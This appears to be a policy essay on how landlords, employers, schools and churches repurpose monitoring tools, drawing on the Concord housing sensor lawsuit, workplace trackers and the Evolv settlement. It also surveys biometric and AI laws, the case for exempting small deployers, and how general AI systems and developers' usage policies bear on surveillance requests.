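A lawsuit in Concord, New Hampshire, shows how a planned use can allow a later change of purpose. WSHU's *Concord Housing Authority put high-tech sensors in rentals. Lawsuit claims it's surveillance* (2026) explains that in 2024 the city's housing authority bought 329 monitors from Minut, a Swedish company that markets them mainly to short-term rental hosts who want to prevent parties. Each monitor cost $50, plus $7.50 a month. The board approved $46,060, the price of the devices and one year's subscription. The authority, which had no surveillance specialists, put the sensors on the ceilings of about 300 homes.

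The authority told tenants that the monitors would detect smoking and excessive noise and that it would use the data to enforce the lease, so those uses were planned. But the devices collected other information that the notices did not mention, according to ACLU of New Hampshire's *Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which two tenants filed in September. The monitors detect motion, and about every half hour they scan for signals from Apple devices, which Minut uses to estimate how many people are present.

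The tenants' legal claims are allegations, but their figures come from files the authority released under the state's public records law. Between October 2024 and June 2026, the monitors logged more than 19 million motion events and took more than 134 million noise-level readings. Mark LaValley, who lives alone, had 64,944 motion events in less than seven months, or about 315 a day. His lawyers say the readings show when he woke up on particular days. Terri King was caring for her husband, who had terminal heart failure and dementia. One night in May, her monitor recorded five separate bursts of movement between 1 and 5 a.m.

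The authority's director, Julie Palmeri, told the Concord Monitor that the devices do not record sound, voice or motion, and register only whether noise stays above a threshold for ten minutes. The released files contradict her claim about motion. The authority also says in its defence that it never looked at the motion data, according to Planetizen's *New Hampshire public housing tenants sue over use of monitoring devices* (2026). This may well be true, because the staff seem not to have known the data existed.

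In January 2026 a tenant asked a property manager whether the monitor tracked motion, and the manager wrote back that it did not. When the tenant persisted, Palmeri asked Minut, "Minut monitors don't track motion do they?" A Minut representative replied that the motion-based security alarm was not switched on, and Palmeri forwarded this answer to the tenant. By then the monitors had logged 12 million motion events. The manual the authority had received with its purchase listed the motion sensor.

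Nobody has shown that the authority used the motion or phone data against a tenant, and it says it does not use the crowd-monitoring feature. But the main safeguard against such uses is its own restraint. In May 2024 the board's chair asked for a clear written policy before any installation. The tenants say that in July 2026 there was still no policy on how long to keep the data. A future director could search nearly two years of evening data to enforce a guest rule, and the tenants would have no warning.

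Tenants did not know what noise level would trigger a warning letter, and after enough letters they could face eviction. The alert threshold was 75, 80, 83, 85 or 90 decibels at different times, and neighbours sometimes had different thresholds. One flat's setting changed at least seven times in a month. A sound at 90 decibels has ten times the power of one at 80. Minut describes 70 to 75 decibels as a small gathering with raised voices.

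The monitor was a tool for enforcing the lease, but the authority came to treat removing it as a breach of the lease too. King came close to eviction on that ground, not for smoke or noise. The authority accused her household of removing the monitor nine times in February 2026 and fined her $50 each time, $450 in all, although its notice to tenants had set a $30 fee for reinstalling a monitor. When she did not pay, it served her with an eviction notice. She had never signed the lease addendum about the monitors. The authority dropped the fines and the eviction after a legal aid organisation stepped in.

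The case may never produce a ruling. Gopalakrishnan (2026) reports in *Lawsuit over surveillance devices in Concord public housing enters settlement talks* that the case is on hold while the two sides negotiate.

Private landlords can buy similar devices and are generally not subject to records laws. The ACLU has sued landlords in San Francisco over smart-home systems that tenants say they could not refuse, according to Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Sues San Francisco Landlords over Alleged AI Surveillance in Tenants' Homes*. One plaintiff had lived in his flat for nearly six years when the landlord installed the system. According to the suit, landlords could use the data to profile tenants who seem costly or undesirable. As in Concord, this is a fear about future use.

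An even smaller landlord may need only a doorbell camera to monitor tenants. *Ring's Little-Known AI Apps Let Landlords Monitor Tenants* (Puri, 2026) describes outside developers' apps for Ring cameras that count guests, flag breaches of house rules and track workers. A landlord who installed a camera to protect parcels could therefore change its purpose by adding an app, without signing a contract or getting a board's approval.

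### Activity trackers at work

Employers have similar options. Besides logging keystrokes and taking screenshots, some activity trackers give managers access to the cameras on work phones and laptops, according to *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026). A small firm may not need to buy tracking software, because Microsoft Office and Zoom include features that can track productivity. Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society told the reporter that IT staff are often the ones who turn these features on. In a firm with five employees, the owner may do this.

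Suppose a small accounting firm installs a time tracker to bill clients by the hour. The program counts a minute as active if the employee touches the keyboard or mouse. One bookkeeper spends three of her eight hours on the phone with clients and scores about 62%. Her colleague enters invoices all day and scores 95%. A year later the owner has to cut a job, sorts the staff by score and lays off the first bookkeeper, whom clients like best. The tracker measured keyboard and mouse use correctly, and the firm's bills were right, but the owner did harm by using that measurement to judge who was good at the job.

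Arianna Anaya, who taught writing at a college, discovered that an administrator was using the college's learning system to read her students' essays and her comments on them. The essays often dealt with abuse or family trauma, and nobody had bought the system to monitor staff. A colleague criticised the casual tone of her comments, and a few months later the college did not renew her contract. She does not know why, so her case shows how easily a teaching tool can become a monitoring tool, but not that she lost her job because of the monitoring.

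Lannie Duong, a pharmacist, said her clinic tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in her reviews why she took so long with each patient. Many of her patients spoke little English and needed an interpreter. Even if the recorded times were accurate, a manager who looked only at them would have mistaken the extra work for slowness. Duong went on medical leave and says her employer later ended her employment. Both accounts come only from the workers.

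Bussewitz reports that thousands of employers monitor workers in these ways, but the total does not separate small firms from large ones. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a group that helps employees organise, said that workers with the least power "tend to be testing grounds" for the more intrusive kinds of data collection. If so, cleaners and warehouse staff would be at higher risk than accountants, whatever the size of the firm.

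Vendors can change a tool's purpose too. Researchers from Vanderbilt University, Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, signed up as an employer with nine widely used monitoring services, including Hubstaff, Deputy and Time Doctor 2, then logged in as a worker and captured the data each app sent out. All nine sent outside companies details that could identify the worker, such as a name or email address. The researchers documented 121 instances involving Facebook, Google, Microsoft and AppLovin, an advertising technology firm.

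The apps also sent information on workers' online activity, including internet addresses and device details, to 145 outside domains, one of which belonged to Yandex, the Russian search company. Three of the nine apps could track a worker's precise location while running in the background or after the shift ended, and three required access to the phone's motion sensors before workers could clock in.

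These results show that data left the apps, but not what the recipients did with it. Some of it probably went to firms that host the software, handle logins or report crashes, which most modern apps rely on. The nine popular services are also not a random sample. Still, an employer that bought a time clock had no reason to expect its cleaners' names to reach an advertising company, and could not have learned this from using the app, because the transfers were visible only by intercepting its traffic.

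This finding complicates the argument that vendors should control how their customers use monitoring tools. The small employer may have kept to the stated purpose while its vendor did not.

### The owners' case

Landlords have good reasons for watching shared spaces. All ten of the public housing agencies that GAO interviewed said face recognition can make buildings safer by keeping out people with no right to be there. Some tenants told the Post they were happy to see more cameras outside their doors, though many others complained that the cameras did not work. Federal rules require the Concord authority to keep its buildings smoke-free. Palmeri told another housing group that preparing a smoker's flat for a new tenant costs far more than a monitor. A tenant with asthma who lives next to a smoker may also be glad of a sensor that shows whether the neighbor is smoking indoors.

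Employers can make a similar case. A shop owner whose till is short every Friday needs evidence before accusing anyone, and a video clip protects honest cashiers as well as the owner. Records of hours can also help workers. A home-care worker who was paid for 30 hours can use a log showing 36 to claim the other six, rather than relying on memory.

Supporters also argue that records are fairer than a manager's hunches. Managers have favourites, and neighbours complain about people they dislike. A decibel reading does not depend on who is making the noise. Negrón accepts that many employers use these tools openly and let staff boards review them. The argument is probably strongest in those workplaces.

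But in practice staff often use hunches to decide whom to monitor. New Bedford searched the doorways of tenants it already suspected, and the software supplied proof against them. Concord installed monitors in nearly every flat, but one employee activated one monitor early because of complaints about cannabis. Neither choice is necessarily unfair, since staff have to start somewhere. But measurement removes a manager's bias only if the manager measures everyone in the same way and lets people see their own data, which Concord refused to do for a tenant who asked.

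Owners can reasonably ask why they should ignore proof they already have of a breach. If a camera installed against burglars shows a tenant setting fire to a bin, no sensible rule would stop the landlord from acting. The guest letters are different because the landlord searched recordings made for a serious purpose to find something minor. A workable rule would let staff search footage only for the stated purposes, and act on anything else they found only if it was a crime or a danger to somebody.

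A landlord with six flats could write that rule on one page and give it to the tenants with their leases. Following it would be harder, since he would be policing himself. Vendors could help by making the software prompt for a reason before each search and keep a log that tenants could request. A landlord could still enter "burglary" when he was really checking on a tenant's boyfriend, but a false entry would look bad in an eviction hearing.

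### Do small institutions misuse tools more?

The case for control at the source would be stronger if small institutions changed the purpose of their tools more often than large ones. There are reasons to expect this. The owner of a small firm decides what a camera is for and whether to use it for anything else, with no lawyer or union representative involved. He also knows everyone on the recording, so he may have a grudge against someone or be curious about their private life.

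Large institutions have more data, more people with access to it and more staff to use it. Their lawyers can use footage to win eviction cases, which a part-time caretaker may never have time to pursue. In August 2026 tenants sued the New York City Housing Authority, which runs the country's largest public housing system, and the city's police. They accuse both of covertly using a free internet program to give officers access to the housing cameras, according to City Limits' *NYCHA Tenants Sue Over Police Access to Surveillance Cameras* (2026). If the tenants are right, the authority's legal department did not prevent the covert access. The police call the arrangement a vital crime-fighting tool.

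The known cases cannot show how small institutions compare with large ones, because large and public bodies are easier to investigate. The Concord tenants learned about the motion data through a records law that does not apply to private landlords. A newspaper is also more likely to investigate a housing authority than a landlord with six flats. The Post's investigation covered only agencies with federal grants and found no figures on frequency. GAO chose its ten agencies partly for their range of sizes but did not measure misuse, and neither study compared small institutions with large ones.

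A proper comparison would need the number of improper searches per flat rather than the total. Suppose a landlord with 12 flats makes two searches a year for reasons unrelated to the stated purpose, and a housing authority with 5,000 flats makes 100. The authority makes 50 times as many improper searches, but the landlord makes about 167 per 1,000 flats, compared with the authority's 20.

The study would also have to classify institutions by governance capacity, because an authority with 300 flats and a good privacy officer may do better than one with 3,000 flats and none. All the institutions should use the same product, so that differences in software are not mistaken for differences in behaviour. The researchers would record the purpose each institution gave its tenants or staff at installation, take a random sample of its searches and alerts, and have reviewers who do not know the institution's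 size judge which fell outside that purpose. The researchers would then count consequences such as warning letters, fines, evictions or dismissals, because a search with no consequences does much less harm than one that leads to an eviction.

If 30% of institutions with little capacity and 20% of those with more capacity had changed the purpose of a tool, the study would need roughly 290 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A sample of about 580 is feasible among the 3,300 public housing agencies if HUD made search logs a condition of its grants. Only a vendor would have the logs for private landlords and small employers.

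## Legal duties on the institution and on the vendor

A law can protect a tenant or pupil only if someone at the institution knows about it and has the time and skill to follow it, or if it works without the institution's help. Lawmakers and regulators have banned some uses of monitoring tools, placed duties on vendors and on the organizations that use the tools, and attached conditions to public money. A school or landlord with no lawyer will find some of these rules much easier to follow than others.

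### Banning a use

In December 2020 New York barred public, private and charter schools from using almost all biometric technology, which identifies people by their bodies (Moreira and Fallon, *Update on the Commissioner of Education's Determination*). In September 2023 the education commissioner, Betty Rosa, narrowed the ban to face recognition, which no school may buy or use unless a later order allows it. Her order (New York State Education Department, 2023) cites studies that found potentially more false matches for women, children and people of colour. It also notes that schools could use the technology without parents' consent, and that there was little information about real cases where it had helped prevent violence.

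The head teacher of a 200-pupil school doesn't need to take any action to comply with this ban. It applies from the start of a purchase, since even applying for a grant to buy face recognition counts as buying it. For other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers, the same order lets each school decide after considering privacy, civil rights, the tool's effectiveness and parents' views. A school with no specialist staff would struggle to assess a vendor's claims about effectiveness.

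Bob Vecchio, who runs an association of school boards on Long Island, told Newsday that his group shared many of the state's concerns but wanted security decisions made locally, because schools' needs differ. A school with a restraining order against a violent parent, for example, has a better reason than most to want face recognition. A lack of evidence helped to justify the ban, which also stops New York's schools from producing that evidence, though trials elsewhere could.

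The effect of a ban also depends on how it defines the technology. A ban on face recognition may not cover software that finds a pupil in recorded footage by coat colour, though the software serves much the same purpose. A school that buys ordinary security cameras may get face recognition as one of many features, so someone has to know it is there and leave it off.

Qualifying words make a ban harder to follow. The *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2025*, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would restrict face recognition, fingerprint readers and similar technology in federally assisted housing, starting one year after it became law. It would also cover private landlords. If the owner of a six-flat building let one flat to a tenant with a federal housing voucher, the restriction would apply to the whole building. But the bill would prohibit only surveillance and uses that harm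 tenants' fair access to housing, and it does not define surveillance. A landlord with a face-recognition door lock that records every entry would have to guess whether the lock was legal.

The bill also specifies no penalty and no enforcer. Its most useful provision may be a requirement that HUD publish a report on how landlords had used the technology over the previous five years. The bill has little chance of passing. Govinfo, the US government's publishing site, showed no action on the bill after it was referred to a committee in April 2025, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. The bill-tracking site wtfvote.us lists versions from 2019 and 2021, neither of which became law.

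Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers selling such a system for that purpose as well as using it. Vendors therefore have a reason to stop offering the product, which benefits a small school even if nobody there has read the Act. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. A firm with a turnover of €500,000 would pay at most €35,000.

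The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it does not cover software that judges a pupil's mood from an essay. It also does not cover a church that reads worshippers' faces, as one in Brazil does, because it protects employees and students but not a congregation.

### Duties on the deployer

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover some monitoring tools, including software that evaluates employees, software that watches for cheating in exams and face recognition that picks people out of a crowd. An institution that deploys one must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell employees before using it on them. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and to August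 2, 2028 for AI built into products covered by other safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Small deployers get no exemption from these duties. The Act's relief for small firms mostly helps those that build AI systems, through simpler paperwork and easier access to regulators' testing schemes. Public bodies, however small, have an extra duty. A village school would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using exam-monitoring software, but a supermarket chain would not have to do so before using face recognition at its doors.

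Illinois imposes far fewer duties. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private organisation to publish a schedule for deleting biometric data, tell people in writing what it collects and get a written release before it scans a face or fingerprint. The law has no size threshold, so it covers a church or a landlord with six flats, but it exempts state and local government, including public schools and public housing agencies. A church could get these releases by asking members to sign a form at a registration desk, which is where Churchix's maker wants the camera. A shop can't get a signature from everyone who walks past its camera, so the law comes close to banning watchlists in shops.

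Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, people whose data an organisation collects unlawfully can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. The state's supreme court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that they need not show any further harm, and in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) that every scan was a separate violation. A firm whose 20 employees each scanned a finger twice a day for 250 days would therefore have committed 10,000 violations, with damages of up to $10 million for negligence. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one award, cutting the same firm's exposure for negligence to $20,000.

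Lawyers can earn fees from these cases, so they have a reason to sue firms that no regulator would visit. In *Sekura v. Krishna Schaumburg Tan* (2018), for example, an appeals court allowed a customer to sue a tanning salon franchise over her fingerprints. But a firm can also owe a large sum for a missing form even when nobody has misused the data. A small employer can avoid this with one page of text and a signature, so the duty is a reasonable one for institutions without lawyers.

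A 2024 Colorado law would have required deployers of high-risk AI to take care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis, who had called the law complex when he signed it, approved a replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

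Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and essential public services. A deployer must post a notice that it uses such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the tool's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a review by a trained person who can overturn the result.

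Mary Louis's prospective landlord said it could not override her SafeRent score. She would have been in a much better position under this law, because a Colorado landlord would need somebody who could override it. But the landlord must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", the law does not require anyone to correct a score, and a rejected applicant cannot sue under it.

The law would also cover the small accounting firm that used a time tracker's scores to choose whom to lay off. The owner would have to explain the score's role to the bookkeeper and reconsider the decision if she asked. In a firm with five employees, only the owner has the authority to review that decision. The law probably would not cover a search at a school entrance, and it would not cover a shop that barred a customer after a face match, because shopping is not on the list.

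A landlord with 30 flats who looked the law up online could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it doesn't apply to him. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports an exemption for organisations with 40 or fewer employees, though it advises readers to check the final text. The signed law contains no such exemption. Davis Wright Tremaine, a specialist law firm, leaves housing out of its list of covered areas, but the signed law includes it.

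The start date for enforcement is also uncertain, although Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), a July guide for employers, opens by saying "the dust has finally cleared". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued to block the 2024 law, and the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce that law or its replacement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The replacement may therefore apply for some time before anyone can enforce it.

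### Duties on the vendor

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission settled its case over the advertising of Evolv's entrance scanners. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the terms. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no fine. The settlement requires Evolv to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about its products' ability to detect weapons or ignore harmless items, their false alarm rates, speed or labour costs, or its test results. This includes claims made through a product name, a picture or a customer's endorsement.

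The order helps schools without requiring them to do anything, because a superintendent who cannot check Evolv's claims about false alarms benefits if the company must be able to prove them. But Evolv does not have to publish its evidence, and it can comply by making no claims. Buyers are therefore less likely to be given a wrong miss rate but may still not learn the actual one. The order's detailed terms bind only Evolv, so other makers of weapons detectors are subject only to the general law against deceptive advertising until the agency investigates them.

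Colorado's new law puts a wider duty on vendors. They must give deployers a description of the tool's known limitations and inappropriate uses, and of how to review its results. This suits small institutions, because one document from the vendor can serve thousands of customers. However, the law refers to limitations only in general terms, so a vendor could probably comply without giving a false alarm rate.

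The duty also applies only to uses that the vendor marketed, configured or contracted for. The company that sold the accounting firm its tracker for billing would owe the firm no documents about layoffs, and would not share liability under this law if the layoffs were discriminatory. That is fair to a vendor that did not know about the layoffs, but it leaves a small firm with the least help when it changes a tool's purpose, and it gives the vendor little reason to prevent the change.

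The Evolv settlement also let some school districts cancel their contracts. Evolv had to email each eligible district a notice, and the district had 60 days to cancel through an online form without owing further fees. Before the settlement, Evolv's multi-year contracts included no right to cancel. A district that left early would have owed the fees for the whole term, according to the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024).

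Evolv (2025) reported that five of the 65 customers eligible to cancel did so, and four of the others bought more scanners. The five had 24 scanners, worth about $445,000 a year to the company. The agency had excluded schools that had run a trial of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added more after using the first ones. The 65 had therefore bought without a long trial, and one might have expected many to regret it.

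Evolv's explanation is that its customers are satisfied, and some evidence supports it. Wyoming Valley West, a Pennsylvania district among the 65, increased its number of scanners by half. *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* (Cera and Koppelman) quotes security directors who praise the product. One of them, Lawrence Fernandez of Madera Unified in California, tested the scanners by having police officers carry weapons through them instead of trusting the company. An investment fund affiliated with the article's publisher held Evolv shares, so the publisher had a reason to look for satisfied customers. But districts could leave for free, and four of them spent more money.

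Satisfaction with the scanners is weak evidence that they work as advertised. In Dorchester County, Maryland, they flagged 33,515 possible threats in 145,460 scans over seven months, and staff verified 123 weapons. About 23% of scans set off a false alarm, and about 1 alert in 270 was for a real weapon. Staff and pupils were frustrated, yet Cera and Koppelman found that the community mostly defended the system. Taking 123 weapons from pupils is a good reason to defend it, but the schools still don't know how many weapons the scanners missed.

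A lack of alternatives probably mattered too. One Dorchester email read, "Doing nothing was NOT an option." To replace its scanners, a district would have had to buy metal detectors and retrain its staff in the middle of a school year. Even the five districts that cancelled all asked to keep the scanners until the summer.

Sunk cost, the reluctance to abandon something one has already paid for, is harder to show. The district could not recover past fees whatever it chose. A superintendent who had defended the purchase in public might still have been unwilling to reverse it, but no interview or survey tests this. Inertia is at least as likely an explanation. According to the notice, districts did not "have to do anything" to keep their contracts, so staff in a busy office may never have raised the question of whether to keep them.

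The best way to distinguish between these explanations would be to count how many of the 60 renewed when their contracts ended, since renewing usually takes a decision and some money. Evolv has those figures. The agency could also have required each contract to end unless the district chose to continue it. That would have forced all 65 to consider whether to continue, but a school could have lost its scanners because its district failed to respond.

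The agency may not be able to secure such a cancellation right again. Holyoak supported the case against Evolv but argued that the part of the law the agency used did not give it the power to rewrite contracts. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) backed the order but placed the cancellation right at "the very edge" of the agency's authority. Ferguson became the agency's chairman two months later. A vendor that refused to settle could well defeat the right to cancel in court.

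### Conditions on money

HUD can restrict what its grants pay for without a new law. In April 2023 it made face recognition ineligible for its emergency safety and security grants, which can pay for smoke alarms and carbon monoxide detectors (HUD's *PIH Notice 2023-10* (2023)). Even a housing agency with no lawyer is likely to learn about the condition, because it has to read the rules to apply. The condition also reaches the smallest agencies, since the 2024 round gave priority to those with fewer than 250 homes, according to PHADA's *HUD Now Accepting Applications for Emergency Safety and Security Grant Program*.

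The rule covers only this one programme. HUD told the US Commission on Civil Rights that agencies could still buy face recognition with other HUD money (*Written Testimony of the Department of Housing and Urban Development*, 2024). An agency could spend its safety grant on locks and lighting and use the money it saved to buy the cameras. The rule also applies only to purchases. Landlords' trade press noted that HUD had never required agencies to remove systems they already had (Yoo, *Bill Seeks to Ban Use of Biometrics in Public Housing*, 2025).

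Reports that agencies violated HUD's ban seem to be mistaken. Biometric Update's *Pair of US politicians want face biometrics ripped out of public housing* states that, according to The Washington Post, agencies had violated the ban in several instances. But the Post, as quoted in Techdirt's *Public Housing Contractors Are Using Federal Money To Inflict Biometric Surveillance Misery*, reported that HUD announced the ban after the newspaper had shown it evidence of face recognition in public housing. The camera purchases that the Post found therefore came before the ban and did not violate it.

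Those purchases do show what the rule was meant to stop. According to Multifamily Dive, the Post listed 13 cities that had used HUD grants to buy cameras capable of face recognition. Seven said they did not intend to use the feature. The other six planned to look for people barred from the buildings or to help police investigations, and Cincinnati planned to search for lease violations. A rule about purchases is hard to apply to cities like the seven, because a camera may be able to recognise faces whether or not the buyer wants it to.

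HUD told the commission that it keeps no list of agencies that use face recognition and receives none of their surveillance records, so the absence of known breaches since April 2023 is not evidence that agencies have complied. If HUD did find a breach, it could give the agency 30 to 120 days to fix it and impose sanctions after that. An auditor could look for breaches by checking the camera models listed on a sample of invoices, which would be cheap because HUD already funds the purchases.

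HUD has relied on advice for everything else. In September 2023 Richard Monocchio, a senior official, wrote to agencies that surveillance should identify only threats to residents' safety. He acknowledged "verified instances" in which agencies had over-monitored residents and punished them (Monocchio (2023)). The letter is short and clear, so it suits a small agency better than most regulations do, but following it is not a condition of the grant.

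### Should small deployers be exempt?

Supporters of exempting small institutions argue that compliance takes nearly the same amount of work whatever the institution's size. If an impact assessment takes 40 hours, a landlord with six flats spends nearly seven hours per flat on it, while one with 6,000 flats spends 24 seconds. The small landlord may also do the assessment badly or copy one from the internet, so tenants may gain nothing from it. Supporters add that heavy duties could push small landlords to sell to large ones, which have more data and more lawyers to use it against tenants.

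Opponents answer that an exemption removes protection where institutions are least able to check a tool. A wrong score that keeps an applicant out of a flat does the same harm whether the landlord employs three people or 3,000. Headcount is also a poor measure of how many people a tool affects. A management company with 12 employees and 1,500 flats might receive 2,000 applications a year, while a factory with 200 employees might hire ten people.

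Under a compromise in Colorado's 2024 law, a deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees would not have needed a risk programme or its own impact assessment if it did not train the system on its own data, used it only as the developer intended and gave people any assessment the developer had supplied. It would still have had to notify people and let them appeal. A small landlord would thus have kept the inexpensive duties that tenants notice, while the vendor did the technical work.

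The replacement dropped the exemption along with the duties it covered. Institutions of any size in Colorado must now give notice and explanations under this law, but none has to assess a system's impact. Small firms have about the same obligations as before, while large companies, which could afford an assessment, have fewer. Small landlords may also be worse off, because a vendor's impact assessment would have been the most detailed evidence available to them.

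The disagreement over exempting small institutions is sharpest about paperwork. Almost any institution can put up a notice or write a letter explaining a refusal, so there is little reason to exempt anyone from those duties. Few small institutions can test a system for bias, so requiring it will mostly produce bad tests. Human review is a harder case because it takes time and an independent person, which a firm with five employees does not have, although a trade association could provide a reviewer for its members.

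### Counting enforcement

Whether exemptions matter depends partly on how often anyone enforces the rules against small deployers, and nobody seems to publish a count.

| Rule | Who can act on a breach | What records exist |
|---|---|---|
| New York's ban in schools | The state education department | Certificates from some schools that they have stopped using face recognition |
| Illinois's biometric law | Anyone whose data an organisation collected unlawfully | Court filings, with no official count by size of firm |
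| Colorado's new law | The attorney general only | Yearly totals for developers and deployers, from January 2028 |
| The Evolv order | The Federal Trade Commission | The company's sworn compliance report, complaints and refund requests |
| HUD's grant rule | HUD | No list of agencies that use face recognition |

The regulators' best-known cases concern large companies, such as Evolv and Rite Aid. This may be a sensible use of a small staff, since one order against a vendor can affect hundreds of schools. But it gives a corner shop or a small landlord little reason to expect a regulator to contact them.

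Colorado's figures will separate vendors from deployers but not small deployers from large ones, which limits their usefulness. The reporting requirement also expires on January 1, 2030, so the attorney general will have to publish the figures only twice.

The budget suggests that there will be few investigations. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about 830 hours. At 20 hours each, that would cover about 41 investigations a year if the employee did nothing else, but the department also has to write the rules. The attorney general can assign other staff, and probably would for a serious case, but not for hundreds of small landlords.

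Until 2030 the attorney general must also normally give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation before suing. A landlord who knows the law could therefore ignore it until the state sent him a letter, though a court could penalise him if the state proved that he had knowingly violated it. For a landlord who has never heard of the law, the letter is a cheap and fair way to learn about it. The 60-day period suits institutions without lawyers only if the state sends many letters.

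A regulator could measure compliance without waiting for complaints. Fair housing groups in the United States already send testers who pose as applicants to find out whether landlords discriminate. They could send testers to 300 small landlords who use screening scores and record how many posted a notice, explained a refusal within 30 days and offered a review by someone who could change the result. A sample of that size would estimate the compliance rate to within about six percentage points. If most of the landlords complied, small institutions would be easier to regulate than advocates of control at the source assume. If only one in ten did, extending the duties to small landlords would have changed little for their tenants.

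## General AI systems and the case for upstream control

A general AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, can draft letters, sort spreadsheets, describe pictures and monitor people. An institution that already has an account can start monitoring by typing a request. It doesn't have to sign a contract or ask a governing board for money, steps that slow down the purchase of a monitoring tool. No vendor's reviewer checks the answer before somebody acts on it.

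Some AI assistants both help staff and monitor them. Scientific American describes Patty, a chatbot that Burger King is putting into employees' headsets. It tells them when a soda fountain is running low and tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you.

Camera products that rely on a general model for serious decisions still seem rare. *VESSI* (2026) describes a research system that analyses surveillance video with vision-language models, which describe images in words. It calls real-world use in high-stakes settings limited and underexplored. Simpler uses, such as the Ring apps that count guests, came sooner.

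Small models that anyone can download can already do part of the work of surveillance. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, 2025) tested four of them on two public video collections. Each model described a clip in words, and software then chose the label that best fitted the description. The models did well on simple, obvious events and badly in noisy scenes. Showing them examples first made some more accurate but could also increase false alarms. Larger current models probably do better, but a landlord who wants to know when somebody came to a door only needs a model to recognise a simple event.

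### Three requests

Suppose the pastor of a church with 300 members uploads two years of attendance lists and asks an assistant which members are drifting away. The assistant compares each person's recent attendance with their earlier habits and returns 40 names. A gym manager who wants to know which customers might cancel would upload a similar file and ask a similar question. The developer could detect the pastor's request, because the text reaches its servers, but couldn't tell from the file whether the members know what he is doing. The pastor means well, but his request would be harder to defend if he added donation records and prayer requests and asked whose marriage was in trouble.

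A landlord with 30 flats asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, to turn his door-camera pictures into a log of visitors. The agent writes a program that downloads the pictures each night, records the time and flat, and groups pictures of the same person. The agent's developer can see the instructions and code while the agent works. If the finished program sends each picture to the developer's model, the developer can see those too. If it matches faces with free software on the landlord's laptop, the developer sees nothing after the agent finishes, and the camera company sees only a customer downloading his own pictures.

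An employer with 12 staff exports a month of messages from the office chat and asks a general AI system for a summary. Few people would object if she wanted to know what the team had agreed about the Christmas rota. Then she asks who complains about her most. She has uploaded nothing new, but she is now using a record of work to gather information about individual employees.

| Request | Who outside the institution could notice | Similar harmless request | What makes the difference |
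|---|---|---|---|
| Which members are drifting away? | The developer, and the app vendor if the pastor uses church software | A gym asks which customers may cancel | Whether members know, and which records he adds |
| Build a log of visitors | The developer while the agent works, then perhaps nobody | A shopkeeper counts deliveries | Matching faces and linking them to flats |
| Summarise the staff chats | The developer, the chat app's vendor and perhaps the cloud host | A team asks what it agreed last week | Questions about named people |

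A cloud host runs the model on its own computers for other businesses. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* (2025) says Google has a process to detect abuse by business customers of its generative AI. If the pastor, landlord or employer ran an open-weight model on an office computer, nobody outside would notice these requests.

### What the developers forbid

Four large developers restrict monitoring in their current terms: Anthropic's *Usage Policy*; OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20; Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024); and Microsoft's 2025 code of conduct for business customers.

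| Developer | Faces | Tracking and monitoring | Inferring emotions | Decisions about jobs and homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No face recognition to track people without their consent | No tracking of movements, communications or associations without consent, even in data already collected | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | A qualified person must review the recommendation, and the person affected must know that AI was involved |
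| OpenAI | No face databases without consent, and no live identification in public spaces | No monitoring or profiling with private or sensitive information without authorisation | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | No high-stakes automation without human review |
| Microsoft | No identification by face without Microsoft's approval | No ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking without valid consent | Banned | Appropriate human oversight |
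| Google | No use of biometrics without legally required consent | No tracking or monitoring without consent | Not mentioned | Human supervision of harmful automated decisions |

Some of these rules go further than the law. Unlike the EU's ban on inferring emotions, Anthropic's and Microsoft's terms apply to churches, so they would bar a pastor from using the companies' models to read worshippers' moods from their faces.

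Most of the other rules depend on consent, and a developer usually cannot see whether people have given it. Read literally, Anthropic's ban covers analyzing the pastor's attendance lists, since they show people's movements and associations, unless the members have agreed. A sentence on the membership form might be enough, and the gym's terms probably include one already.

The landlord's case is clearer. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* tells users not to use agents for face recognition, or to track people's movements "without notification or consent". The usage policy itself requires consent, so a landlord who only put up a notice in the lobby might wrongly think he had complied. OpenAI's ban on live identification in public spaces probably would not cover him, because he works from stored pictures of a private building. Its ban on face databases without consent would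 apply if his program stored faces for matching.

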